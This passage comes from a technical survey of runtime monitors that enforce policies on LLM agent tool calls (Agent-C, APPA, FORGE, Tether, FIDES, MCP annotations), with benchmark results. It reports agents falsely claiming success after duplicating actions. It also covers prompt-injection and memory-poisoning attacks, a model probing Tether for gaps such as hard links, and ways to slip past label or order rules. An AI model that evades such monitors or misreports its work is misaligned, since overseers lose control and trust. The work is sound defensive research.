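Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, DynaGuard and agents with no safeguard. For AgentSpec, they wrote the shop's and the airline's policies as rules. DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model, received the policies in English. Both safeguards rejected calls they classified as policy violations.

The team added 17 tasks to each of τ-bench's retail and airline domains. In these tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids. One customer insists that a delivered order is still pending so that he can cancel it. Another tries to cancel a stranger's flight.

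In the table, conformance and utility are measured on the ordinary tasks. Utility counts only runs in which the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. Harm is the share of the added tasks in which the agent broke a rule and did what the customer wanted. All figures are percentages.

| Model and safeguard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Retail harm | Airline conformance | Airline utility | Airline harm |
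|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 0 | 100 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 2.0 | 79.3 | 38.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 19.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 13.7 | 35.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 0 | 100 | 43.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 29.4 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 11.8 |
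| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 0 | 100 | 42.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 3.9 | 71.3 | 38.0 | 2.0 |

Agent-C's 100% conformance follows from its design, which lets a call run only if the trace can still comply with the rules. A lower score on the same rules would indicate a bug or an unmet obligation. The harm scores are therefore also zero, regardless of how many adversarial tasks the team tried, because a run counts as harmful only if the agent broke a rule.

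An agent can follow every written rule and still violate the policy those rules represent. The retail policy requires the customer's explicit consent before the agent changes an order. A tool called `action_confirmed`, added to make this requirement checkable, records the consent in the trace. The model calls this tool, so Agent-C can verify that the model recorded consent but not that the customer gave it. The policy also prohibits making up information, but rules about tool calls cannot enforce this in the agent's replies.

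The gain in utility is an empirical finding that no theorem predicts. Refusals can leave an agent stuck. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, DynaGuard raised conformance from 37.7% to 77.1% but cut utility from 25.5% to 9.6%. In one task, it rejected many calls and the agent never finished.

With Agent-C, the same model completed 53.3% of the retail tasks without breaking a rule. Without a safeguard, it followed the rules in 37.7% of runs, whether or not it completed the task, so the improvement cannot come only from runs that already complied. In one task that the team examined closely, the model tried to look up an order before authenticating the customer, was refused, then authenticated the customer and completed the task.

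The gains were smaller for the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 3.9 percentage points on retail tasks, or four to five tasks out of 115, and 1.5 points on airline tasks, or less than one task out of 50. With Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, AgentSpec had higher utility than Agent-C, despite its lower conformance.

The comparison with AgentSpec partly reflects how Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules. AgentSpec's conditions are Python functions, which could in principle query a database, although Kamath and colleagues consider AgentSpec unable to express conditions on the state of tools. They did not test AgentSpec or DynaGuard with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.

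Agent-C made runs slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, compared with 333 without a safeguard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. With the two smaller Qwen3 models, Agent-C roughly doubled the running time.

### Telling the agent what to do next

The MENTOR tests give more evidence on whether advice helps. Anand and colleagues used workflow tasks with a written manual and no human customer to talk to. They scored the agents by pass^5, which requires success in all five attempts at a task.

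GPT-5.4 mini improved on all four sets of tasks in one benchmark. On the two sets adapted from a later version of τ-bench, its score rose from 21% to 40% for retail tasks and from 34% to 61% for airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 55% to 64% on the airline tasks, but only from 23% to 26% on the retail tasks, a difference well within the margin of error. On 51 banking tasks from another benchmark, the older open-weight model Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76%.

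The other safeguards compared, including AgentSpec and DynaGuard, helped less. Anand and colleagues attribute this largely to the lack of guidance, since without it agents often kept repeating a blocked call.

Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to act on written advice too. For open-weight models, MENTOR can therefore change the next-token probabilities, ruling out tokens that lead only to forbidden calls and favouring those that lead to useful calls. This raised Llama 3.1's scores in the first benchmark from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because arguments that are acceptable separately can be forbidden together.

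These scores are not comparable with Agent-C's 100%, because the benchmarks' own evaluators determined whether a run succeeded. A run could therefore satisfy every rule in MENTOR and still fail. One possible cause is a faulty rule, since a language model translated the manuals into logic. Another is a misread tool result. If a tool returns free text, a second model classifies it, for example by whether it reports a distance below 500 km. That model is part of the trusted computing base, and an error can make the monitor apply the wrong rule.

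*AgentLTL* (2026) reduces this dependence on a model's reading. Developers write LTL rules directly in terms of the tools' typed arguments, and the recorded call and its response determine which conditions hold. This works best when tools return structured data. If a tool reports the distance in a sentence, something still has to extract the number.

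## Policies that combine labels with call history

Labels describe data, and a list of past calls describes events. An agent that handles refunds can go wrong in both respects.

A shop's agent might refund an order and later call `refund` again with the same arguments. Both calls come from a trusted context and pay the same customer, so a monitor that checks only labels allows both. A rule that permits one refund per order would block the second call.

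Order rules have the opposite gap, as the email to Bob showed. An agent that must get a manager's approval before emailing a customer about a refund can get that approval and still include another customer's home address in the email. A confidentiality label on the address would block that email.

A developer could use separate monitors for labels and call history. The advantage of a single monitor is that, when it blocks a call, it can determine whether an earlier step, an approval or a different way of reading the data would make the call permissible.

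### A label and a log

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps a running label for the agent's context and a log of completed effects. The label consists of a set of permitted readers and a trust level. When a tool reports success, APPA adds to the log the effects that the developer declared for that tool, such as "HR review completed".

The developer writes a contract for each tool, which states the label its result should have, the effects it produces and the conditions for calling it. A condition can set a minimum trust level, require that all recipients be permitted readers, or demand an approval. Two further conditions use the log:

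- **prior(k)**, "has happened", holds if effect *k* is in the log.
- **no_prior(k)**, "has not happened", holds if effect *k* is not in the log.

In one of the team's test tasks, the agent may not announce that an HR review is complete until the log contains the review. In another, it may email a release code only once, and a "has not happened" condition blocks a second email.

### Calls that may or may not have happened

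If the shop agent's refund call times out, the customer may or may not have received the money. APPA does not log calls with unclear outcomes, so the condition "has not happened" still holds for the refund and the monitor allows another attempt.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents repeat an action in this situation, using simulated services for billing, email and similar work. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, leading models told to act exactly once looked for the result before retrying, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still being processed, they found no result and duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

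Li also proved that checking before retrying cannot solve the problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. The proof compares a case where the first request never arrives with one where it arrives very late. Until the late request arrives, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that finishes the task in the first case must eventually retry, so it also retries in the second case and pays twice.

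A monitor can count requests instead of completed calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example from Dogwood, Amazon's language for rules about an agent's past calls. Three requests for $2,000 transfers arrive before any transfer has finished. A $5,000 cap on completed transfers lets all three through, while the same cap on requested transfers blocks the third. But for refunds, counting requests would also block the retry of a refund that had failed.

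A better remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent attaches to a request and repeats when it retries. The service carries out at most one request per key. When Li added support for these keys to every tool that changes something, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Kravchenko and colleagues say that a check that an action "has not happened" is reliable only if the tools use such keys or someone later reconciles the log with what actually happened.

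The log must also reach back far enough to include the earlier calls a rule checks. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule in Amazon's product can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session. Each session starts with an empty history, so a limit of one refund per order would not stop a second refund in a new session the next day.

### A check before the call and another on its result

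Some tools read and send data in a single call. In one of APPA's test tasks, `share_legal_packet` reads a confidential finance ledger and emails it to a lawyer outside the company. Before the call, the agent has read nothing confidential, so its label is

(trusted, {internal, external}).

A monitor that checks this label allows the call because the external lawyer is a permitted reader. The tool then reads the ledger and sends it, so the ledger's label reaches the context only after the data has left the company.

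APPA first joins the current label with the label in the tool's contract:

(trusted, {internal, external}) ⊔ (trusted, {internal}) = (trusted, {internal}).

The lawyer is not a permitted reader under the new label, so APPA blocks the call before the tool reads or sends anything. The labelled loop that Costa and colleagues describe checks a call using the labels of its arguments and context, and adds the labels of stored data only after the tool has run. With that loop, a developer would have to split a tool that both reads and sends data into two tools, or give it a stricter policy.

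The early check depends on the contract, so APPA also checks the actual result before the model can read it. If the result is more confidential than stated in the contract, this second check can keep it out of the context, but it can't recall an email that the tool has already sent.

APPA also warns the agent about label creep. If a call would tighten the context label, the agent has to accept the change explicitly or find another way to do the task.

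### What can clear a blocked call

Kravchenko and colleagues worked out which later events can make a blocked call permissible:

| Reason for the block | What can clear it |
|---|---|
| The context is not trusted enough, or a recipient is not a permitted reader | A one-time approval or a registered transformation of the data |
| A required earlier effect is missing | The earlier step, or an approved exception |
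| An effect that must not have happened is in the log | Only an approved exception |
| The call would tighten the label and the agent has not accepted this | Acceptance, or making the call in a disposable branch |

An agent cannot clear a block in the first row by gathering more information, because a join never makes a label less restrictive. No later step can clear a block in the third row, because the log only grows.

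Suppose an agent's task is to read a customer's support ticket, which only staff may see, and then report the bug it describes on a public website. Reading the ticket directly would rule out the public report. The agent can have a registered program remove the private details before the ticket enters its context, or it can read the ticket in a branch. It can also accept the tighter label and give up the public report. If it later needs to email one person outside the company, it can ask for approval of that email.

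An approval covers one exact call, including its arguments, and the monitor discards it when the call runs. The approval doesn't change the label or the log, so the next email to the same person needs a new one. The approver may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and the developer limits what each may approve. An agent under an attacker's control cannot forge an approval or exceed those limits, but it can still request an approval, and the approver can grant it by mistake.

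APPA searches the possible combinations of these steps and reports to the agent which combinations would unblock the call. The search always ends, and it finds a working combination if the registered steps allow one. It does not cover changes outside the system, such as a colleague giving someone access to a file.

### Disposable branches

A branch is a temporary copy of the agent that starts with the same conversation and the same label. Anything the branch reads tightens only the branch's label, so the agent's label stays the same if the agent discards the branch. This works only if the agent opens the branch before it reads the restricted data, because a branch inherits whatever the agent has already read.

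The agent fixes the format of the branch's answer beforehand. In one example, a branch reads a public issue tracker and may return only a ticket number, a severity and a component, the last two chosen from fixed lists. APPA rejects free text and unbounded numbers. As with the typed answers in FIDES, an attacker can still make the branch return a false value. The developer has to decide whether to treat the returned values as trusted and who may read them.

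A branch can call tools, unlike a quarantined model, and discarding the branch does not undo what those tools did. All branches share one log, so if a policy allows a call only when another call has not happened, an agent cannot avoid that condition by making the second call in a branch.

### APPA in 6,600 runs

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on two benchmarks with three models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks based on a list of threats from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Bench-Corp has 20 office tasks that the team wrote, including those with the ledger and the release code. Half the runs used an extra prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions embedded in data.

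The evaluation compared APPA with two versions of FIDES, one that only tracks and checks labels and one that also hides data and uses a quarantined model. The table shows average percentages over the three models, and the Bench-Corp figures combine both prompts.

| System | AgentThreatBench, normal prompt: utility | Attack success | AgentThreatBench, extra prompt: utility | Attack success | Bench-Corp: utility | Attack success |
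|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded agent | 87.5 | 13.1 | 92.5 | 52.2 | 91.0 | 32.8 |
| APPA | 69.7 | 0 | 71.9 | 0 | 89.2 | 0 |
| FIDES, label checks only | 66.4 | 0.3 | 66.4 | 28.6 | 40.5 | 31.7 |
| FIDES with hiding | 44.2 | 1.1 | 50.6 | 16.1 | 41.0 | 31.2 |

No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with APPA. But these runs reuse 44 task designs, and if each design counts as one trial, a true attack success rate of up to about 7% is still plausible.

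Removing APPA's recovery steps lowered task completion on Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna. The full system completed 88.0% of the tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35.0% when APPA no longer offered ways to clear a block. No attack succeeded in either reduced version, so the security came from the checks rather than the recovery steps.

The comparison with FIDES is much less informative. The team configured both versions of FIDES and wrote policies that left out several rules Bench-Corp tests, including exact recipients, required earlier steps, one-time release and outside approval. On Bench-Corp, these policies stopped almost none of the attacks and still cut utility by more than half, which suggests they suited the tasks poorly. On AgentThreatBench with the extra prompt, all 103 successful attacks on the simpler version used memory poisoning, and its policy did not check the path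 from stored memory to the user. A more careful FIDES policy could have closed that path, but labels alone could not have enforced the rules about earlier steps.

The authors also have a commercial interest in the result. Kravchenko, the corresponding author, lists an address at Archestra, which builds a security gateway for AI agents. Another author, Matvey Kukuy, is Archestra's chief executive and announced the gateway in *Archestra Platform* (2025).

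They left out AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test most other systems. GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted every injection in 160 unprotected runs of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, so a defence could not have lowered the attack success rate. They add that each AgentDojo task ends once the agent reaches a single goal, so keeping the context clean for later steps brings no benefit.

### Deriving labels from the history

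Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use one rule language for both purposes. Their monitor, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with a link from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Developers write rules in Datalog, a language for database queries. In simplified form, a policy might contain these rules, where ":-" means "if":

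```
untrusted(e) :- depends_on(e, d), untrusted(d).
blocked(a)   :- sends_outside(a), untrusted(a), secret(a).
blocked(a)   :- protected_call(a), not approved(a).
```

The first rule passes a label along the graph, the second blocks a leak, and the third requires an earlier approval. The graph is useful when several agents work at once because it separates events that could have influenced a call from those that only happened before it.

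On AgentDojo, agents with FORGE completed 62.5% of tasks without attacks, compared with 33.2% under a pure information flow policy and 83.7% with only a prompt that repeated the user's request. FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, about the same rate as under the information flow policy. Its guarantee assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and that the graph is accurate. The monitor could miss a leak if the graph lacks a link, or block a harmless call if the graph has an unnecessary one.

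### Tether: a label for every file

APPA and FORGE require information about what a tool call does. This may not be clear from a shell command, since a script's name gives little indication of which files the script reads. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that gets this information by running the command in isolation.

In their main example, an agent may upload status reports to GitHub but must not upload the company's server inventory. It runs three commands:

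1. It uploads `report.txt`.
2. It copies the inventory over `report.txt`.
3. It uploads `report.txt` again.

The first and third commands are identical. Tether allows the first and blocks the third, because the copy gave `report.txt` the inventory's label.

A Dogwood rule can also block the third command, by searching the history for a copy from the inventory to the report. But the rule fails if the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report. The developer needs a separate rule for two copies and another for three. With *m* ways of copying and chains of up to *k* copies, there are m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns to cover, or 120 for three ways and four copies. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block harmless files. Labels avoid this choice because each copy passes the label on,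 so one rule covers a chain of any length.

Tether keeps a label for the agent's context and for each file and network address, along with the agent's privilege level. Its policy language has 11 actions, such as read, copy and upload, and each changes these records in a fixed way. Reading a file into the conversation tightens the context label, whereas copying a file changes only the label of the copy. A simplified rule looks like this:

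```
on upload(file, host)
if context_label ⊔ label(file) ⊑ public
then allow else deny
```

Some rules about call order fit this form. For example, a policy can stop the agent from gaining administrator rights after it reads untrusted data. The language cannot yet count calls or require an earlier approval, so it could not prevent the second refund. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding action counts to the language.

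Like Flowsh, Tether runs each command on a temporary file layer and checks network requests before they leave. It records the command's system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data) and translates them into the 11 actions. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as if it contains data from the first. It releases a network request only if the policy has allowed everything the command has done so far, and it discards the file changes if the policy forbids any of the actions.

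### What Tether's proofs cover

The policy engine is written in Lean, which also checks the proofs about it. Four of the proved properties hold for every policy: adding permissive rules cannot override a denial, no rule can bypass a policy that another policy requires, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the labels and privileges unchanged.

The team also proved that seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their tests hold for runs of any length. One is that if the agent's context starts with no data labelled secret, none ever enters it. Another is that sensitive data can reach only local machines and the application's own services. A language model helped write these proofs, but Lean checks every step.

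The proofs assume that Tether correctly translates system calls into the 11 actions. Linux offers many ways to copy a file, so the team tested the translation by generating random chains of file operations, carrying them out by different methods, and comparing Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get past the monitor. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the team fixed the gaps they found, such as missed hard links, which give one file a second name.

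### Tether on recorded agent runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also did a harmful side task. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a judge model for Claude Code, with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

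| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks, including some hidden inside scripts, which Auto Mode missed. On LinuxArena, however, Auto Mode with Tether's policy was nearly as secure as Tether and blocked fewer harmless runs.

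Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes the task had not asked for to protected files, and 7 involved undeclared websites. A person might have wanted to review those actions anyway. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents. Tether cannot distinguish this incidental access from deliberate reading.

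The 344 attacks include only runs whose actions Tether can trace, so they exclude runs that used databases or background processes, which Tether can block entirely but not analyse. The team also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces, so it may do worse on new tasks. Monitors of this type cannot catch some attacks, such as a harmful change to code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. The team estimates that judging 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena would require a model to read the content.

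## What people have to write before any of this works

Tether's developers wrote the 24 rules of its test policy themselves and refined them on benchmark traces. Every other monitor described so far needs similar preparation. People have to label data, describe tools and write rules. The monitor then enforces what they wrote, including any mistakes.

### Six kinds of input

| Input | Who can supply it | When it changes | Error that blocks good work | Error that lets harm through |
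|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on data sources and fields | The data's owner | With each new source, field or audience | Naming too few readers, or distrusting reliable data | Naming too many readers, or trusting text that outsiders can edit |
| Descriptions of what each tool reads, writes and reveals | The tool's developer | With new versions of the tool | Listing data the tool never reads | Omitting data it reads or a recipient it contacts |
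| Policies on calls | The organisation that deploys the agent | With new tools or company rules | Requiring trusted input where untrusted input is harmless | Leaving a consequential tool without a policy |
| Rules about order | The people in charge of the procedure | With the procedure | Requiring a step that some cases don't need | Omitting a required step |
| Functions that expose a tool's state | The tool's developer | With the tool's database | Wrongly reporting that a condition fails | Wrongly reporting that it holds |
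| Permitted exceptions | The data's owner or an appointed approver | As new cases come up | Omitting a legitimate release | Releasing more than the case needs |

No single person knows all of this. The developer of a calendar tool knows which records it reads but not what a particular company considers private, and the people who know the company's rules have rarely read the tool's code.

*SPA* makes the deployer responsible for the labels and policies. For each tool, the deployer sets the highest confidentiality level the tool may receive and the lowest integrity level it accepts. The deployer also assigns confidentiality and integrity levels to the tool's output, because a tool can return secrets in response to a harmless question. SPA checks at startup that the levels form valid lattices, but it cannot check whether the deployer has assigned the right level to, for example, payroll data.

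State functions require programming. One that Agent-C's rules use, `payment_method_same`, checks whether a refund would go to the payment method the customer used for the order. Each tool needs its own functions because tools store their data differently.

### Counting the calendar agent's list

The two rules that Doshi and colleagues give for the calendar agent take only a few sentences. To enforce them, a monitor needs about 14 entries:

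| Input | Entry | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Only an event's attendees may read its details | 1 |
| Tool descriptions | What each of the three tools reads, writes and reveals | 9 |
| Policy on calls | Everyone who receives an email must be allowed to read its contents | 1 |
| Order rule | After each `update_event`, one email to every attendee | 1 |
| State function | Who attends a given event | 1 |
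| Exception | The user may agree to a disclosure | 1 |

Some tools are harder to describe than they look. `update_event` changes the calendar, but it also sends data to attendees if the calendar service automatically notifies them of changes. `send_email` may leave a copy in a folder that another tool can read later.

Whoever writes the state function also has to decide when it reads the attendee list. Suppose the agent removes Bob from a meeting. If the function reads the list after the change, the order rule does not require an email to Bob, who most needs one. The function must also match attendees to email addresses, and Bob may have several.

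A strict monitor would block even a harmless email that gives Bob only the new time. The agent proposed three o'clock because of the medical appointment, so the new time is partly derived from private data. The user's agreement to move the meeting could count as permission to tell Bob, but a developer has to write that exception and limit it to the time.

These entries do not protect the agent from a malicious meeting invitation. For that protection, the developer would add a trust label for event text and require trusted input for `update_event` and `send_email`, bringing the total to 17 entries. With the basic planner, a single invitation from an outsider could then block both tools, because the agent lists all events before it resolves a conflict.

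The format of *SPA* would require 12 values for the three tools, two for the user's request and two for what the agent may show the user. None of these 16 values would express the duty to notify attendees.

### How the list grows

The number of tool descriptions grows in proportion to the number of tools, *n*. The number of rules about which tool may follow which can grow as *n*², because there are *n*² ordered pairs, including each tool followed by itself, which matters for repeated refunds. Most pairs need no rule, but someone has to check which ones do.

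| Tools | Description entries, at three per tool | Ordered pairs | Ordered sequences of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 74 | 222 | 5,476 | 405,224 |

If one agent had all 74 of AgentDojo's tools, a 75th would add three description entries and 149 new pairs.

Tool developers cannot work through these pairs in advance because they don't know what other tools an agent will have. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) notes in a post about tool annotations that users often combine tools from several servers in one session.

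When the concern is where data goes, labels avoid most of this growth, as they did for Tether's chains of copies. If event details carry a label, the calendar agent needs no separate rule against `list_events` followed by `send_email`. If the developer later adds a tool that posts to Slack, the same confidentiality policy can cover it once the monitor has a list of who reads each channel.

Labels cannot replace rules about procedures, since no label implies that an email must follow an update. Developers can save work on these rules by grouping tools. If 74 tools fall into five classes, such as "sends data outside the company", there are only 25 ordered pairs of classes to consider. However, a tool placed in the wrong class gets the wrong rules.

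The list also needs maintenance. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, argue that hand-written access policies quickly become inadequate because agents change their plans as they learn new facts. They add that healthcare, finance and education define sensitive data differently. They give no measurements, and the argument applies to some inputs more than others. An email has the same recipients whatever plan the agent follows, so a label based on them stays valid. But a rule that lists the permitted steps of a task may fail when the agent finds another reasonable way to do it.

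### One default for a whole source

The number of labels on individual items grows with the data. A calendar with 2,000 events and five fields per event has 10,000 fields to label, and every new event adds five.

Doshi and colleagues replace all these labels with one default rule, that event details are kept private from non-attendees. The monitor works out each event's permitted readers from its attendee list. When the user invites Carol to a meeting, she becomes a permitted reader without anyone editing a label.

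This works because the calendar already records who shares each event. Emails have senders and recipients, and shared documents usually have access lists. A text file on a laptop may have no useful record of its audience, so somebody has to choose a label for the file or its folder.

A default can also be wrong for particular items. If a company holiday lists no attendees except the user, the agent can't mention it to anyone else. If an event lists a mailing list as an attendee, the default may give hundreds of people access to its details. The developer can add exceptions, but this makes the list of rules longer.

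### What a wrong label does

An overly strict label adds to label creep. Once the agent reads a harmless event marked as readable only by the user, it cannot email anyone else. A label that is too loose may do no harm while the context also contains a correctly labelled private event, because the join of the two labels is still private. Storing values in variables removes this protection, since each value keeps its own label.

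People are also more likely to notice a label that is too strict than one that is too loose, because a blocked task leads to a complaint, while a call that a loose label lets through produces no report from the monitor. If an organisation corrects only the errors that people complain about, its labels will become looser over time.

Attackers can look for the loose ones. Suppose an agent reads 100 fields that outsiders can edit, and whoever labels them wrongly marks each one as trusted with a probability of 1%. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one gap is

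1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

One field wrongly marked as trusted may be enough for an attacker who finds it. If the same share of fields were wrongly marked as untrusted instead, the errors would block only the tasks that use those fields and any later calls their labels affect.

The developers of *SPA* leave it to future research to measure how well their system copes with such errors.

### Where the experiments got their labels

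AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues had to create them before testing FIDES. They inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients. They also considered inferring which fields to trust, since mail servers can authenticate a sender's address and outsiders cannot alter some timestamps.

To get a clear baseline, the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. If an attack used the body of one email, they treated the bodies of all emails as untrusted. The tools had wrapper functions that attached the labels as the agent read the data. An email's subject and body got separate labels, but a record nested inside another record got only one label.

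The team also wrote instructions that teach the model to handle variables and tuned them by hand on the workspace tasks. The inventory above leaves out such instructions because the guarantee does not depend on them. Poor instructions lead to unfinished tasks, but the monitor still checks calls the same way.

A developer labelling a real mailbox does not know where attacks will appear. No attack broke FIDES's policy, but every attacked field in that test had the right label, so the result does not measure how often a developer would overlook one. In a more demanding test, someone would label the data without seeing the attacks.

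Different labelling could have raised or lowered utility. The labelling treated transaction amounts and dates as trusted, and a more cautious developer might not have, which would have blocked more calls. But it treated even colleagues' emails as untrusted, so a developer who trusted authenticated colleagues could have allowed more. The published completion rates are therefore a poor guide to how FIDES would perform on data that nobody has labelled yet, where the result depends heavily on the default label.

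For Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues translated the written policies that come with τ-bench into formal rules. Two of their examples show how easily a translation can depart from the original.

The shop's policy lets the agent identify a customer by email address or by name and ZIP code. The example rule for looking up an order accepts only a search by email, so on its own it would block a customer who had given a name and ZIP code. A complete set of rules needs to allow both methods.

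The refund rule is too loose. Apart from the original payment method, the policy allows only an existing gift card in the customer's account. Slightly simplified, the formal condition is:

```
payment_method_same(order_id, payment)
or contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The second line checks only whether the payment method's identifier contains the text "gift_card", not whether the card exists or belongs to the customer. Kamath and colleagues describe the condition as a faithful translation, but another rule or the refund tool has to make those other checks. A conformance score of 100% does not rule out this kind of gap.

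### What MCP tools declare about themselves

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an agent application that connects to it. Servers can attach optional annotations to their tools, including four yes-or-no hints:

| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes |
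| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside parties | Yes |

The default values are cautious, but the Model Context Protocol project reports that many servers provide no annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Even accurate hints would supply little of the calendar agent's list. They could mark `list_events` as read-only and `send_email` as reaching outside parties, but they have no way to record that event details are for attendees only. The open-world hint also covers both sending data out and bringing untrusted text in, which need different policies.

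Tool results can also carry annotations giving their audience, priority and time of last change, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification. The audience values in its examples are "user" and "assistant", so a monitor cannot use them to determine whether Alice or Bob may read the result.

The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the protocol's C# library, tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. A server can describe a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. Annotations therefore reduce a deployer's work mainly for servers it already trusts, such as those run by its own company. A company that runs both the server and the client can also put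 its own labels in a metadata field, `_meta`, but other clients will not recognize them.

Other parts of the specification affect anyone who writes rules for MCP tools:

- **Changing tools:** A server may change its list of tools, and it can notify clients that ask for such updates. Someone then has to describe any new tool.
- **Shared names:** Tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. A rule that identifies a tool only by name could apply to the wrong one.
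- **No sessions:** The protocol does not connect one call to the next, so the monitor has to keep its own record of labels and past calls.
- **Output formats:** A server may declare the fields that a tool returns. This gives the deployer a list of fields to label, and clients can check that results match it.

One proposal for richer annotations, SEP-1913, covers trust and sensitivity. GitHub and OpenAI staff co-wrote it after they encountered gaps in their own use of MCP. According to a summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* (2025), SEP-1913 would let servers mark results as sensitive or private and record where they came from. The sensitivity marks would persist as data moved through a session, and a search with mixed results could mark each item separately. This would be much closer to what information flow control needs, though a dishonest server could still supply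 false marks.

SEP-1913 is not part of the Model Context Protocol standard. The project's list of accepted and final proposals, which has entries dated up to October 2026, does not include it. An interest group is considering it alongside five other proposals. The group's charter, published by the project, allows it to recommend changes but not to make binding ones, and still lists as an open question whether tool results should carry new annotations.

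For now, a monitor for MCP needs labels from somewhere else. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, which intercepts every MCP tool call at a gateway and can enforce information flow policies there, but these policies also depend on annotations that someone has provided.

### What labelling cost in older software

Programmers wrote information flow labels long before there were LLM agents. Jif, an extension of Java, makes labels part of variables' types, and its compiler rejects code that could violate them. The compiler works out the labels of local variables, so programmers write labels mainly where parts of a program meet, such as on function inputs and outputs.

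SELinux, an access control system for Linux, assigns a type to every process and file, and permits an action only if a rule allows it for that pair of types. People therefore write rules only for the permitted pairs, but the policies that come with major Linux distributions still contain tens of thousands of rules. The distributions' maintainers write these rules once for all their users, and they group types so that one statement can cover many pairs.

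Ernst and colleagues measured this work for Android apps in *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store* (2014). The developer labels the app's source code, a checker tests whether the code respects the labels, and an auditor at the store reviews the exceptions. The labelling took about 6 annotations per 100 lines of code. An auditor who did not know the app needed about 30 minutes per 1,000 lines. In a test on 72 apps, including 57 Trojans written to defeat this kind of analysis, the checker detected 96% of the malware whose harm involved information flow and 82% of all the malware.

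At those rates, a tool with 5,000 lines of code would need about 300 annotations and two and a half hours of review. Describing the same tool from the outside takes only the three or four entries counted earlier. But the app store's checker compared the annotations with the code, while a monitor that has access only to an agent's tool calls has to rely on the description being right.

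## Deriving rules from hazards, and letting software propose labels

People can reduce this work in two ways. They can start from the harms an agent might do and write rules only for the harms that matter, as Doshi and colleagues propose for agents with a narrow task. Or they can let software draft the labels and rules and then check the drafts, an approach tried in several systems from 2025 and 2026.

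### From a harm to a rule

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method common in aviation and in work on autonomous vehicles. Engineers use it to look for accidents that come from interactions between parts of a system, even when every part works as designed. The leak to Bob was this kind of accident.

Doshi and colleagues adapt the method to agents in six steps:

1. List the people the agent affects, including those who never use it. For the calendar agent, these are the user and the other people at her meetings.
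2. Write down what each of them values.
3. Turn each value into a loss.
4. Work out which behaviour of the agent could cause that loss.
5. Decide which losses are serious enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
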